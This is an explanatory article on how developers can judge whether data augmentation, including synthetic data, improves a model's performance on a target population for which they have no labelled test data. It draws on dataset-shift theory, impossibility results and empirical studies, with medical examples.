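# How developers can tell whether data augmentation helps a population they have no test data for

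## The problem and why it is circular

Data augmentation means adding transformed or synthetic examples to a machine-learning model's training data, usually because developers have too few real examples. In *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) describe a hospital with this problem. It is developing a clinical prediction model from a small dataset, so it adds synthetic patients from a pre-trained generative model and finds that the prediction model scores higher in cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the data and scoring the model on the rest). The hospital then deploys the model in a different clinical setting, with different patients. The improvement might not appear there, or might even reverse, and the hospital cannot find out beforehand because it has no representative data from the new setting.

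The hospital is hypothetical, but its way of checking is common. Of the 127 studies in *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, 83 augmented their data and only 11 reported external validation, a test on data from outside the development sample. In *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images*, Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues (2026) reviewed 160 medical imaging studies and found that adding synthetic images to real ones was associated with a median accuracy improvement of 4.3% relative to training on the real images alone. They warn against taking this as evidence that augmentation will help in every population or clinical setting.

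### Definitions

The development distribution, P, represents the population and conditions that the developer's data came from. (Many papers call P the source distribution.) The target distribution, Q, represents the population and conditions in which people will use the model. The loss, ℓ(θ; z), is the penalty for the error that a model with parameters θ makes on a single case z, such as 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one. The expected loss on Q, L_Q(θ), is the average loss over Q.

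The developer trains a base model, θ_base, on the original data. The augmented model, θ_aug, comes from the same training procedure applied to the original data plus the added examples. In the formalisation by Kulynych and colleagues, augmentation has achieved its purpose when

L_Q(θ_aug) < L_Q(θ_base).

Nobody can observe L_Q directly. The normal way to estimate it is to take a representative test set, meaning m labelled cases from Q (or cases sampled in a known way, so that weighting can make them match Q), and to average the model's loss over them:

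L_Q(θ) ≈ (1/m) × [ℓ(θ; z₁) + … + ℓ(θ; z_m)].

In-distribution validation, such as the hospital's cross-validation, does the same calculation on held-out cases from P, so it estimates L_P. At best, the hospital learned that L_P(θ_aug) is lower than L_P(θ_base), which is enough to show that augmentation helps on Q if P and Q are alike. If they differ systematically, the comparison may still be informative, since a slight difference between two hospitals need not make everything learned at one useless at the other. Kulynych and colleagues' claim that the comparison then "provides no useful information about generalization to Q" is therefore too strong as a general rule. But a developer who has only data from P cannot tell from the score how much of the result will carry over to Q.

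### The circular argument

Kulynych and colleagues call the resulting difficulty a circular dependency. In steps, it runs as follows.

1. The claim that augmentation helped is a claim about Q.
2. Checking that claim takes labelled cases from Q.
3. A lack of data from Q is what prompted the augmentation.
4. So the developers who most need the check are the least able to make it.

The problem is practical more than logical, because the same shortage of data creates the need for augmentation and prevents developers from testing whether it works. Each premise can be disputed, and the kinds of evidence developers offer in place of a representative test set count against different premises.

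Premise 1 is nearly true by definition. It stops mattering only where a gain on P reliably brings a gain on Q, and experiments that test the same models on their original population and on other populations can show how often that happens.

Most of the alternatives challenge premise 2. Some need no labels from Q. Mathematical proofs show that, under stated assumptions, data from P, possibly combined with unlabelled cases from Q, determine or bound the loss on Q, and a family of estimators is designed to estimate a model's accuracy from unlabelled target data. Others replace Q with a labelled stand-in test set from another hospital, a public dataset, a simulated shift or a generative model. A developer can also cite experiments in which researchers had target labels and found that a similar augmentation worked, but it is unclear how far those results generalise. According to the review *Harnessing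 Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (2026), augmentation can improve predictions for target populations unlike the training population, but the field still lacks a recognised statistical framework for when it does.

Premise 3 treats a shortage of training data and a shortage of test data as the same problem. Kulynych and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may have the hundreds of target cases that a test can require but not the thousands that training requires. The premise can also be challenged because a deployed model processes cases from Q every day, but those cases rarely come with correct answers. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, noted that data gathered after deployment lack expert labels, which makes performance difficult or impossible to assess. By that stage, any errors are also already affecting patients.

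The four steps apply whether or not the added data is synthetic. Kulynych and colleagues write that without representative test data, a developer cannot verify the effect of augmentation "or any other algorithmic intervention". A developer who reweights the training cases or changes the model's architecture has the same problem. Leaving the data alone does not solve it, because L_Q(θ_base) is as unknown as L_Q(θ_aug). A developer who declines to augment avoids one source of error but has no measurement showing that the base model is safer.

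Augmentation makes the difficulty harder to see. In medical imaging, Castro and colleagues distinguish data scarcity, a shortage of labelled examples, from data mismatch, a difference between the data in the laboratory and the data in the clinic. Adding examples visibly reduces scarcity because the dataset grows, but whether it also reduces mismatch depends on where the examples come from.

### Where the added examples come from, and what they are for

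Kulynych and colleagues classify augmentation in two ways. The first is by augmentation source, meaning whatever the added examples derive from. In bootstrapped augmentation, the source is the developer's own dataset, as when the hospital fits a generator to its records and samples new patients from it. In external augmentation, the source is something else, such as another institution's data, a pre-trained image or language model, or expert knowledge in the form of a causal model.

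Bootstrapped augmentation can make a model less likely to fit chance patterns in a small sample, an effect known as regularisation, but it cannot add information about Q that the original data lacked. If the hospital's records include no patients from some group, a generator fitted to those records has no basis for generating them. If the records are skewed, the synthetic patients will share the skew or exaggerate it. For this reason, Kulynych and colleagues think claims of "more representative" data from purely bootstrapped augmentation probably overstate what regularisation can do.

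The largest recent test of the bootstrapped kind gives them some support. In *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid*, Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh (2026) audited 91 methods for generating synthetic cases of a rare class, such as patients with an uncommon complication. Under the usual check, a synthetic case passes if the real patient nearest to it belongs to the rare class. Many of the methods interpolate between two real rare-class patients, so the nearest real patient is often one of those two, and the synthetic case passes. On a well-known diabetes dataset, 30 of the 91 methods passed this check. Hassanat and colleagues then hid half of the real data from the generator and looked for the nearest patients in the hidden half, and no method passed.

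Their criterion is strict, since real rare-class patients also fail it where the two classes overlap. The results on usefulness are more telling. The median gain in F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was below 0.01 over the best of three simple alternatives: doing nothing, weighting the rare class more heavily, or moving the threshold at which the model raises an alarm. Most of the methods also worsened calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. These comparisons all used withheld data from the same datasets, so they concern P. Hassanat and colleagues conclude that developers must measure validity again at the place of deployment.

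The distinction between bootstrapped and external is less clear than the names suggest. A developer who rotates photographs of skin lesions uses no outside images, but does rely on outside knowledge that a lesion's orientation doesn't affect whether it is malignant. Such knowledge can be wrong for the task. For example, mirroring a chest X-ray moves the heart to the other side of the body. The legal analysis *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) treats augmented data in general as dependent on both the collected data and contestable assumptions about the population behind them. The augmented data can end up more or less faithful to that population than the collected data.

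Kulynych and colleagues also distinguish cases by the developer's goal. Sometimes the developer wants more data for P, as when a hospital will use the model on its own future patients, including minority groups. Then P and Q are the same, held-out records are a representative test set, and the only remaining problem is sample size, which can still be serious for a small minority group. In other cases, the developer wants the model to generalise to a Q that differs from P, and the circular argument applies in full.

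The problem applies even when the augmentation source is good. External data can carry real information about Q, as in the experiments of Ktena and colleagues, whose image generators learned partly from unlabelled pictures taken in the deployment setting. But a developer must already know a fair amount about Q to judge whether a source is informative about it. Even relevant information can harm the model if the generator renders an unfamiliar disease slightly wrong or the synthetic cases crowd out useful real ones. An informative source therefore makes a lower L_Q more likely but does not show that L_Q fell. Kulynych and colleagues point out that a practitioner who copied the Ktena method without labelled target data could not tell whether it had worked.

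### A case where test data exist

For contrast, Kulynych and colleagues use an example of augmentation that developers can easily check. Image generators learn from pictures paired with captions, and captions scraped from the web are often brief, wrong or irrelevant. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI and Microsoft built a captioning model, tuned it on a small set of long, detailed descriptions, and used it to re-caption their training images. This is external augmentation because the captioning model adds knowledge of visual detail that the scraped text lacked.

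To isolate the effect of synthetic captions, Betker and colleagues trained three otherwise identical image generators, one on the original captions, one on 95% short synthetic captions and one on 95% long, descriptive ones. They then scored how closely 50,000 generated images matched their prompts. Both models trained with synthetic captions did slightly better than the baseline on prompts written by people, and markedly better on descriptive synthetic prompts. The full product, DALL-E 3, satisfied 70.4% of the prompts in DrawBench, a public benchmark, against 49.0% for its predecessor. They caution that this second comparison reflects many improvements besides the captions.

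Testing also exposed flaws in the augmentation. The captioner was unreliable at describing where objects were relative to each other, and it tended to invent species names for plants and birds. DALL-E 3 was weak on both points. The captions had brought in errors as well as knowledge from an external source, and the developers could see this because they could type a prompt and look at the picture. A hospital can't check its model this easily, because its test cases are patients and finding the correct label may take a biopsy or years of follow-up.

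Even here the answer depends on which prompts one takes to represent Q. In *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained image generators on different mixtures of short and long synthetic captions and scored them on GenEval, a benchmark with short prompts. On the original prompts, the model trained only on long captions scored 0.17 and the model trained only on short ones scored 0.47. When a language model first expanded each prompt into a paragraph, the long-caption model scored 0.73 and the short-caption model 0.60. Short and long test prompts would therefore have led to opposite decisions about the same training data. Zeng and colleagues chose long captions and built the rewriting step into their system, in effect changing Q to suit the model, which a hospital cannot do with its patients.

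### How P and Q can differ

Dataset shift means any systematic difference between P and Q. Researchers classify shifts by which part of the data changes. Here x stands for a model's inputs (such as a scan or a set of blood values) and y for the label it should predict (such as the diagnosis).

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the chance of each label given the inputs, p(y | x), stays the same. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, give the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on an older population. This is pure covariate shift only if patients with the same measurements, including age, have the same risk in both populations.

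Label shift is a change in how common each label is, p(y), while the disease looks the same in those who have it, so p(x | y) doesn't change. It matters because the best prediction for a patient depends on how common the disease is. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a pandemic, during which the same symptoms indicate the disease more strongly. Suppose a test detects 90% of the ill and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy. If 2% of patients have the disease, about 16% of those flagged are ill, but if 20% have it, about 69% are.

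Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and label, p(y | x). In the same survey's chest X-ray example, radiologists would have labelled a patchy opacity bacterial pneumonia before 2020, but the correct label for the same image might afterwards be COVID-19 pneumonia.

Subpopulation shift changes the proportions of the groups in a population but not the groups themselves. In the notation of *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), P is a mixture of groups with weights α₁, α₂, …, and Q is a mixture of the same groups with different weights β₁, β₂, …. Suppose that 90% of a hospital's patients have advanced disease and 10% have early disease, while in general practice 30% have advanced disease and 70% have early disease. Suppose also that augmentation lowers the error rate on advanced cases from 10% to 8% but raises it on early cases from 20% to 25%.

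| | Base model | Augmented model |
|---|---|---|
| Error on advanced cases | 10% | 8% |
| Error on early cases | 20% | 25% |
| Overall error in the hospital (P) | 11.0% | 9.7% |
| Overall error in general practice (Q) | 17.0% | 19.9% |

The augmented model would score better on in-distribution validation, but the general practitioners would be worse off with it. A developer who knew the proportions in Q could discover this from the hospital's own data by reweighting the error rates by group. But only about 20 of 200 held-out patients would have early disease, so the difference between a 20% and a 25% error rate in that group would be one patient.

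Real cases usually involve more than one kind of shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes a start-up that developed a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company used samples from university students instead. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly, and it would have done as well on held-out samples from the same collection, because any marker of age would distinguish the groups. Such a marker is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in P but not in Q. The textbook classifies the case as covariate shift, but the relation between input and label also differs, because nearly every older man in the company's data was ill, while many in the clinic would be healthy. Butler and colleagues call such combinations joint shifts and consider them "more common than not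 in healthcare".

Terminology also varies between papers. In *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2020), "label shift" means a change in p(y | x), which most other papers call concept shift. Castro and colleagues prefer "prevalence shift" for a change in how common a disease is and "annotation shift" for a change in how experts label the same image. A developer who reads that a method copes with label shift needs to check which definition applies.

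A harder problem is that identifying the kind of shift also requires knowledge of Q. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that does well in cross-validation at one hospital and fails at another. Investigators see that the inputs are distributed differently, treat the problem as covariate shift, and reweight the data, with little effect. The hospitals use different monitoring equipment, so the same patient produces different readings at each, and the relation between vital signs and sepsis differs too. The model needed recalibrated measurements. The investigators could not have learned this from the inputs alone, because detecting a change in p(y | x) requires labels. Without labels, a developer who assumes a particular kind of shift has to defend that assumption from knowledge of how each hospital produces its data.

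## What can be proved without labelled target data

### What a labelled sample measures

Suppose a developer picks m cases at random from Q, obtains the correct label for each, and keeps them all out of the model's training. By definition, the loss on any one of these cases has an expected value of L_Q(θ). The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, so

E[(1/m) × (ℓ(θ; z₁) + … + ℓ(θ; z_m))] = (1/m) × m × L_Q(θ) = L_Q(θ).

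The estimate is unbiased, meaning that any one sample may give a figure that is too high or too low, but there is no systematic error in either direction. This holds only if the model stays fixed. If a developer uses the same cases to choose the best of twenty versions, the winner's score will be biased upward.

The standard error measures how far a sample's average loss typically falls from the true average. If the m cases are independent and their losses have standard deviation σ, the standard error is σ/√m. When the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, σ equals √(e(1 − e)), where e is the true error rate. With a true error rate of 17% and 100 cases, the standard error is √(0.17 × 0.83 / 100) ≈ 0.038, or about 3.8 percentage points. Halving it requires four times as many cases.

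By the same argument, the average loss on a random sample from P is an unbiased estimate of L_P(θ). A larger sample brings the estimate closer to L_P but doesn't change the gap between L_P and L_Q. Suppose a model's error rate is 11% on P and 17% on Q. A million random cases from P would give an estimate of about 11%, with a standard error of about 0.03 points, which is six points too low for Q. An estimate from forty random cases from Q would typically be off by about six points too, and one from a hundred would typically be closer than the estimate from the million cases from P.

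### A gain on P that is a loss on Q

Those two error rates come from the earlier example of a hospital (P) and a general practice (Q). Group 1 is the patients with advanced disease, and group 2 is those with early disease. The only change is that the augmented model is now wrong on 24% of group 2 instead of 25%. The table weights each group's error rate by that group's share of the patients.

| | Base model | Augmented model |
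|---|---|---|
| Error on P | 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 20% = 11.0% | 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 24% = 9.6% |
| Error on Q | 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17.0% | 0.3 × 8% + 0.7 × 24% = 19.2% |

Augmentation lowers the error by 1.4 points on P and raises it by 2.2 points on Q. If group 1 makes up a share w of a population, augmentation reduces the error there by 0.02w − 0.04(1 − w) = 0.06w − 0.04. The augmented model is therefore better when group 1 makes up more than two thirds of the patients and worse when it makes up less. More data from P would give more precise estimates of the four error rates, but it would not show what share of Q belongs to group 1.

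### When a gain on P must carry over

A guarantee is possible without target labels if P and Q are close enough. It uses the total variation distance, TV(P, Q), the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Suppose every loss lies between 0 and M.

1. The difference L_Q(θ) − L_P(θ) is a sum over all possible cases z, in which each case contributes ℓ(θ; z) × [Q(z) − P(z)].
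2. Cases that are more common in Q than in P push the sum up. Their total excess probability is TV(P, Q) and none has a loss above M, so they add at most M × TV(P, Q). Cases that are more common in P can only pull the sum down.
3. So L_Q(θ) is at most L_P(θ) + M × TV(P, Q). By the same reasoning with P and Q exchanged, it is at least L_P(θ) − M × TV(P, Q).
4. In the worst case the augmented model is at its upper limit on Q and the base model at its lower limit. Subtracting one from the other gives

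L_Q(θ_base) − L_Q(θ_aug) ≥ [L_P(θ_base) − L_P(θ_aug)] − 2M × TV(P, Q).

A gain on P therefore carries over to Q whenever it exceeds 2M × TV(P, Q).

In the two-group example, M is 1. If patients within each group are alike in both places, P and Q differ most in the probability of belonging to group 1, which is 0.9 in P and 0.3 in Q, so the distance is 0.6. The gain on P would have to exceed 1.2, which is impossible for an error rate, and the actual gain is 0.014. With that gain, the guarantee holds only if the distance is below 0.007, which means group 1 must make up more than 89.3% of Q, whereas the true break-even point is 66.7%.

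The guarantee is so loose because it has to hold for every pair of models, including pairs in which augmentation does harm only on the cases that are more common in Q. A developer who knows the group proportions in Q can get a much tighter result by reweighting, as in the table above, provided each model's error rate within each group is the same in both populations.

Unlabelled data also cannot confirm the condition. A case z includes its label, so TV(P, Q) covers differences in labelling as well as in inputs. The distance between the input distributions alone is never larger than TV(P, Q), so unlabelled target data can show that P and Q are too far apart for the guarantee, but not that they are close enough.

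Learning theorists have a less crude bound with a similar weakness. Ben-David (2012), in the lecture *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, states it as

error on Q ≤ error on P + A + λ.

The term A compares the inputs of P and Q only in regions where two candidate models would disagree, and a developer can estimate it without target labels. The term λ is the smallest total error, on P plus on Q, that any single candidate model achieves. It is small if one model could serve both populations and large if the labels follow different rules. Calculating it takes labels from Q. Tian's lecture notes, *Lecture 2* (2024), replace λ with the average difference between the two labelling rules, but calculating that also takes labels from Q. Even a developer who knew both terms would have only an upper limit on each model's error, and the model with the lower limit may not have the lower error.

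### Why unlimited unlabelled data are not enough

Distances summarise the data crudely. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a better method could extract more in the most favourable case. A hypothetical developer knows P completely, including its labels, and knows the exact distribution of inputs in Q. The developer lacks only the labelling rule in Q, p(y | x), which gives the probability of each label for each input.

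Their Proposition 1 states that, if the model can be any model, its accuracy on Q is identifiable exactly when the assumptions leave only one possible labelling rule. "Identifiable" means that the observable data and the assumptions together fix a single value. The proof for two labels, ill and healthy, goes like this.

1. Suppose that only one labelling rule is possible. Then for each target input the developer can work out the chance that the model's answer is wrong. Averaging over the target inputs gives the error rate.
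2. Suppose instead that two rules, A and B, both remain possible, and that they give different chances of illness for some inputs that do occur in Q.
3. Construct a model that answers "healthy" for those inputs where A gives the higher chance of illness, and "ill" for those where A gives the lower chance.
4. At every one of those inputs, the model is wrong more often under A than under B. If A puts the chance of illness at 70% and B at 40%, the model answers "healthy" and is wrong 70% of the time under A and 40% under B. For all other inputs the rules agree, so the overall error rate is higher under A.
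5. The data from P and the target inputs are the same whichever rule is true. Any method that works from those data must return the same estimate in both cases, and so it is wrong in at least one.

Some models' accuracy may still be knowable, because Step 3 builds a model to suit the argument, and a particular model might have the same error rate under both rules. A developer choosing between a base and an augmented model also has a narrower question than Garg and colleagues do, because the choice requires only the difference between the two models' error rates.

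That difference does need less information, though still more than unlabelled data contain. With two possible labels, the models are both right or both wrong wherever they agree, so those cases cancel out. Where they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let d be the share of target inputs on which they disagree, and let a be the share of those disagreements in which the augmented model is right. Then

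L_Q(θ_base) − L_Q(θ_aug) = d × (2a − 1).

A developer can measure d, the share of target patients on whom the base and augmented models disagree, without any labels. If d is 5%, augmentation has raised or lowered the error rate by at most five percentage points. But it helped only if a, the share of those disagreements in which the augmented model is right, is above one half. If the assumptions allow one labelling rule under which the augmented model is right in most disagreements and another under which the base model is, the unlabelled data are compatible with both a gain and a loss.

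### One set of data, two answers

Garg and colleagues conclude as a corollary that no single method of estimating accuracy can work for every kind of shift. They illustrate this with two overlapping bell curves, and working through the example with numbers shows why the result matters for augmentation.

In a hypothetical example, readings of a blood marker are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and their mean is −1 in healthy patients and +1 in ill patients. Half of the patients in P are ill. The developer has only unlabelled readings from Q, and their distribution is a mixture of 10% of the lower curve and 90% of the upper one. At least two explanations fit this distribution.

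- Under label shift, illness looks the same in both places and has become more common, so 90% of the patients in Q are ill.
- Under covariate shift, a given reading carries the same chance of illness as in P, and high readings have become more common for some other reason. About 72% of the patients in Q are then ill.

Both explanations fit every reading perfectly. A base model might answer "ill" for readings above 0, and an augmented model for readings above −1. Augmentation could easily cause this difference. The best cut-off in P is 0, but adding realistic synthetic ill patients until the ill outnumber the healthy by about 7.4 to 1 would move the best cut-off for the training data to −1.

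| | Base model (cut-off 0) | Augmented model (cut-off −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Error on P | 15.9% | 26.1% |
| Error on Q under label shift | 15.9% | 7.0% |
| Error on Q under covariate shift | 15.9% | 21.6% |

If the shift is a label shift, augmentation cuts the error by more than half. If it is a covariate shift, augmentation raises the error by more than a third. A method that correctly reports 7.0% in one case will report 7.0% in the other as well, where the truth is 21.6%. (Garg and colleagues write that the two kinds of shift give different errors for every model. The cut-off at 0 is a counterexample, and their derivation contains a sign error, but the corollary needs only one model for which the errors differ.)

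Kulynych and colleagues write that synthetic data cannot improve generalisation to a target distribution unless the augmentation source holds complementary information about that target. In this example, the synthetic patients could be faithful copies of the ill patients in P, and under label shift they would still more than halve the error on Q. However, adding so many of them is sensible only if the developer has an outside reason to think illness is much more common in Q.

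Some assumptions determine the labelling rule in Q. Under covariate shift, p(y | x) carries over from P, as long as every kind of input found in Q also occurs in P. Under label shift, the developer can work out the rule by inferring from the mixture of inputs in Q how common each label has become. In both cases the developer can estimate the error on Q by reweighting labelled cases from P. Lang and Liu (2025), in *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift*, proved that a weaker assumption than label shift is enough. They allow the pattern of inputs within each class to change, provided that each input becomes more or less common by the same factor in every class. A pandemic that alters patients' symptoms would fit if it changed the frequency of each combination of symptoms by the same factor for every disease. Their proof also requires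 that every class still occurs in Q and that no class's pattern of inputs is a blend of the others'.

Unlabelled target data give limited help in choosing between these assumptions. Under label shift, the target readings must be a mixture of the patterns seen in P, so developers can rule it out if the readings don't fit any such mixture, but a fit doesn't confirm it, as the two bell curves show. Covariate shift is harder to rule out because it is compatible with any target inputs that also occur in P.

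### What finite samples add to the difficulty

Identifiability is about what unlimited data could settle, but developers have limited data. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) asked when a learner with labelled cases from P and unlabelled cases from Q can be sure of finding a good model for Q. They studied covariate shift together with two further assumptions, that the inputs in P and Q have similar distributions and that some simple rule does well on both. They showed that no learning algorithm can guarantee a good model for Q under covariate shift and only one of these further assumptions.

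In a version of one of their examples, 1,000 evenly spaced points along a line are numbered in order. P consists of the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and Q of the even-numbered points, all labelled 1. Any stretch of the line contains almost the same share of P as of Q, so the inputs are nearly indistinguishable by the distance that Ben-David and colleagues use. Covariate shift holds, because no point has one label in P and another in Q. Yet a model that learns from P to answer 0 everywhere makes no mistakes on P and gets every point in Q wrong.

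Ben-David and colleagues point out that the result doesn't require P and Q to have no points in common. It still holds if each missing point is given a tiny probability, because a learner with an ordinary sample would almost never see those points. This is also why covariate shift is sufficient in Garg and colleagues' setting but not here, since their developer knows the probability of each label even for inputs that P hardly ever produces.

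These theorems are about learning a model, but they also limit testing. If a developer could reliably score any model on Q without target labels, they could score every candidate and keep the best, which would solve the learning problem. Ben-David and colleagues also describe pairs of tasks that look the same in the training data, where reweighting the cases from P to resemble Q greatly improves the model in one task and seriously harms it in the other.

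Ben-David and Urner proved in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the number of cases needed to reliably reach a low error can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. In the version Ben-David presents, the assumptions are that covariate shift holds, every input is at least half as common in P as in Q, and some rule from a simple, known class labels Q perfectly. For a task with a trillion possible inputs, a 90% chance of getting the error below 10% can still take about 775,000 cases from P and Q combined, including unlabelled cases, which can make up most of the sample.

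Such results cover worst cases, in which similar inputs may have unrelated labels. For cases where similar inputs usually share a label, Ben-David also gives a guarantee for a simple method that copies the label of the most similar case in P. The number of cases needed no longer depends on how many inputs are possible, but it grows rapidly with the number of measurements that describe each case. With 20 measurements, halving one of the terms in the error bound takes about two million times as many cases.

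A more recent proof extends the problem to models that give a set of possible answers instead of one, such as a shortlist of diagnoses. Developers usually want the shortlist to include the true diagnosis for, say, 90% of the patients with each disease. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) construct two target distributions that a developer cannot tell apart without target labels. Suppose that 20% of target patients have scans of an unusual type, and that all of these patients have disease c in one distribution but none do in the other. Another 5% of patients have ordinary scans and have disease c in both distributions.

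To reach 90% for disease c in the second distribution, a method must list it for at least 87.5% of the unusual scans. The method will do the same in the first distribution, because the observable data are identical, and more unlabelled scans would not change this. At least 17.5% of all patients in the first distribution will then have c on their shortlist, although none of them has it. Ordinary accuracy has the same problem. A model that never answers "c" for an unusual scan could be right about all the unusual scans in the first distribution, but it would be wrong about all of them in the second.

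Han and colleagues state that their result applies only when the developer assumes nothing about how P and Q are related. It does not rule out guarantees under covariate shift, label shift or another stated relationship between them.

### What theories of augmentation guarantee

Several recent papers prove results about synthetic training data. A developer might cite one as a reason to expect improvement, but whether it supports that expectation depends on which distribution the result is about.

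Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, studied bootstrapped augmentation for image classifiers. They bound the classifier's excess risk, the amount by which its expected loss exceeds the lowest that any model of its type could reach. One term in the bound is

[2α / (1 + α)] × M × TV(P, G),

where α is the number of synthetic images per real image and G is the distribution that the generator produces. This term grows as the developer adds more synthetic images or uses a less faithful generator. Another term shrinks as the training set gets larger. Augmentation lowers the bound only if the benefit of size outweighs the cost of infidelity, and Kua and Song work out that the benefit is at most of the order of 1/√n for n real images. With 10,000 images that is about 0.01, so the generated and real distributions would have to be very close indeed.

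The total variation distance in the bound is between the real and synthetic images, both from the development side. The bound limits the loss on P and does not involve Q. Extending it to Q would require adding M × TV(P, Q), which is 0.6 in the two-group example. Kua and Song say that the bound does not guarantee an improvement even on P, since a lower upper limit on the loss need not mean a lower loss.

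They do prove that the gain from augmentation on P can never exceed the excess risk of the classifier trained on real images alone, so augmentation can do little for a classifier that is already close to the best of its type. They also tested each of four generators with each of four classifiers on six image datasets, and accuracy went up in some combinations and down in others. On five of the six datasets, generators whose images were measurably further from the real ones tended to help less. All the test images came from the same datasets as the training images, so these findings are also about P.

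In *Synthetic Augmentation in Imbalanced Learning*, Ma and Zhang (2026) ask how many synthetic cases of a rare class a developer should add. They analyse the balanced loss, which gives the two classes equal weight whatever their frequencies, and find that the best number depends on the direction of the generator's errors. In one of their examples, the rare class is centred at 1 and a biased generator centres its synthetic cases at 0.5. With 2,000 common and 100 rare cases, the usual rule of making the classes equal in size adds 1,900 synthetic cases. The best number is 7,600, because the extra weight on the rare class offsets the generator's bias. Under the usual rule, the model never reaches the best balanced loss, however much data the developer collects.

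In other problems, synthetic cases cannot improve the rate at which the model learns because both classes already pull the best model's parameters equally hard, a condition Ma and Zhang call local symmetry. Rebalancing then corrects nothing, and the synthetic cases add only the generator's errors. In simulations of such a problem, every generator that had to estimate something from the data failed to improve the balanced loss, and more synthetic cases typically made it worse. Only an ideal generator that sampled from the rare class's true distribution steadily improved the loss.

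A developer can't tell from theory alone which situation applies, because the formulas depend on the true distributions and on the generator's unknown errors. Ma and Zhang therefore recommend trying a range of amounts and keeping the one with the lowest balanced loss in cross-validation. This is sensible, but it relies on validation data that come from P with the classes reweighted.

The analysis does cover one kind of target population. Its results hold for any chosen class weights, not just equal ones. If Q differs from P purely by label shift, and the developer knows how common each class is in Q, then using those proportions as weights makes the weighted loss equal to L_Q. The developer can then choose the right amount of augmentation for Q by cross-validating on their own data. This conclusion depends on the assumption of label shift. In the example with two bell curves, the same procedure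 would favour the augmented model, which is the worse one under covariate shift.

### Whether real shifts are worst cases

An obvious objection to the impossibility theorems is that they use distributions contrived to make the developer fail, such as odd and even points on a line, which do not resemble data from real hospitals. Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024) build a theory on this objection in *Beyond Discrepancy*. They observe that many large models work well on data quite unlike their training data, which distance-based bounds would never have predicted, and they look for an assumption that would explain it.

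Bhattacharjee and colleagues assume, roughly, that some representation of the data makes P and Q look alike and keeps the information needed to predict the label. The developer doesn't know which one. Suppose each case has two measurements, and one of them alone is enough to predict the label in both P and Q. They describe three possibilities.

- One measurement predicts the label poorly in P. The developer can discard it using data from P alone.
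- Both predict the label well in P, but on one of them the target cases have values far from any seen in P. Unlabelled target data are enough to discard that one.
- Both predict the label well in P, both have familiar values in Q, and they imply different labels for the target cases. Only labelled target data can decide between them, although a small number may be enough.

This improves on the pessimistic bounds because it shows that success on a distant Q can have an explanation other than luck. The developer still has to assume that a suitable representation exists among the candidates, which neither P nor the target inputs can establish. In the last case, a method that needs no labels would amount to guessing, even though nobody designed the shift to defeat it.

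Han and colleagues provide some evidence on ordinary shifts. Using only labels from P, they set thresholds for which answers a model lists, aiming to include the right answer 90% of the time. They compared a single threshold for all classes with a separate one for each class. Separate thresholds should protect the classes on which the model does worst. The table shows how often the list included the right answer in the target data, averaged over the tenth of classes with the lowest rates.

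| Shift | Single threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising actions, new people | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| Recognising actions, new camera views | 82.6% | 89.7% |
| Recognising actions, a different dataset and sensor | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Photographs with added corruption | 56.4% | 70.6% |
| Clip art to photographs | 81.5% | 89.3% |
| Sketches to photographs | 86.9% | 78.0% |

The refinement helped in four of the six settings, did nothing in one where both versions had already failed, and made matters worse in another, where the average list also grew from about 5 answers to 14. Han and colleagues report that a developer could not have predicted these outcomes from any statistic available from the source thresholds alone. They add that this is consistent with their theorem but does not prove it. The study concerns thresholds, not augmentation, and six settings are too few to estimate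 how often such a change goes wrong. However, the datasets are standard in research and were not chosen adversarially.

The reply is also wrong about how unusual a shift has to be to reverse a comparison. In the two-group example, the groups and each model's error rate within them are the same in both places, and augmentation lowers the error rate by two points in group 1 and raises it by four points in group 2. The overall gain becomes a loss once the share of group 1 falls from 90% to below two thirds, a smaller change than the one between the specialist hospital and the general practice in the example. The theorems don't show how often real populations differ in this way. Researchers have to measure that in experiments where they have labels for both populations.

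## Experiments comparing in-distribution scores with scores elsewhere

Researchers who have labels for two populations, P and Q, can score the same models on both and check whether models that do better on P also do better on Q. They have done this for tens of thousands of models, mostly image classifiers. Their studies often merge two questions. The first is whether higher scores on P go with higher scores on Q across many different models. The second is whether one change to one model that produces a small gain on P also produces a gain on Q. Most of the evidence is about the first question, but a developer who has just added synthetic data needs an answer to the second.

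### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to the large neural networks of the time. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out data from P and on data from elsewhere, rescaled both accuracies with the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, and plotted one against the other. The probit transform converts an accuracy into the point on the standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so the transform stretches out small differences near 100%.

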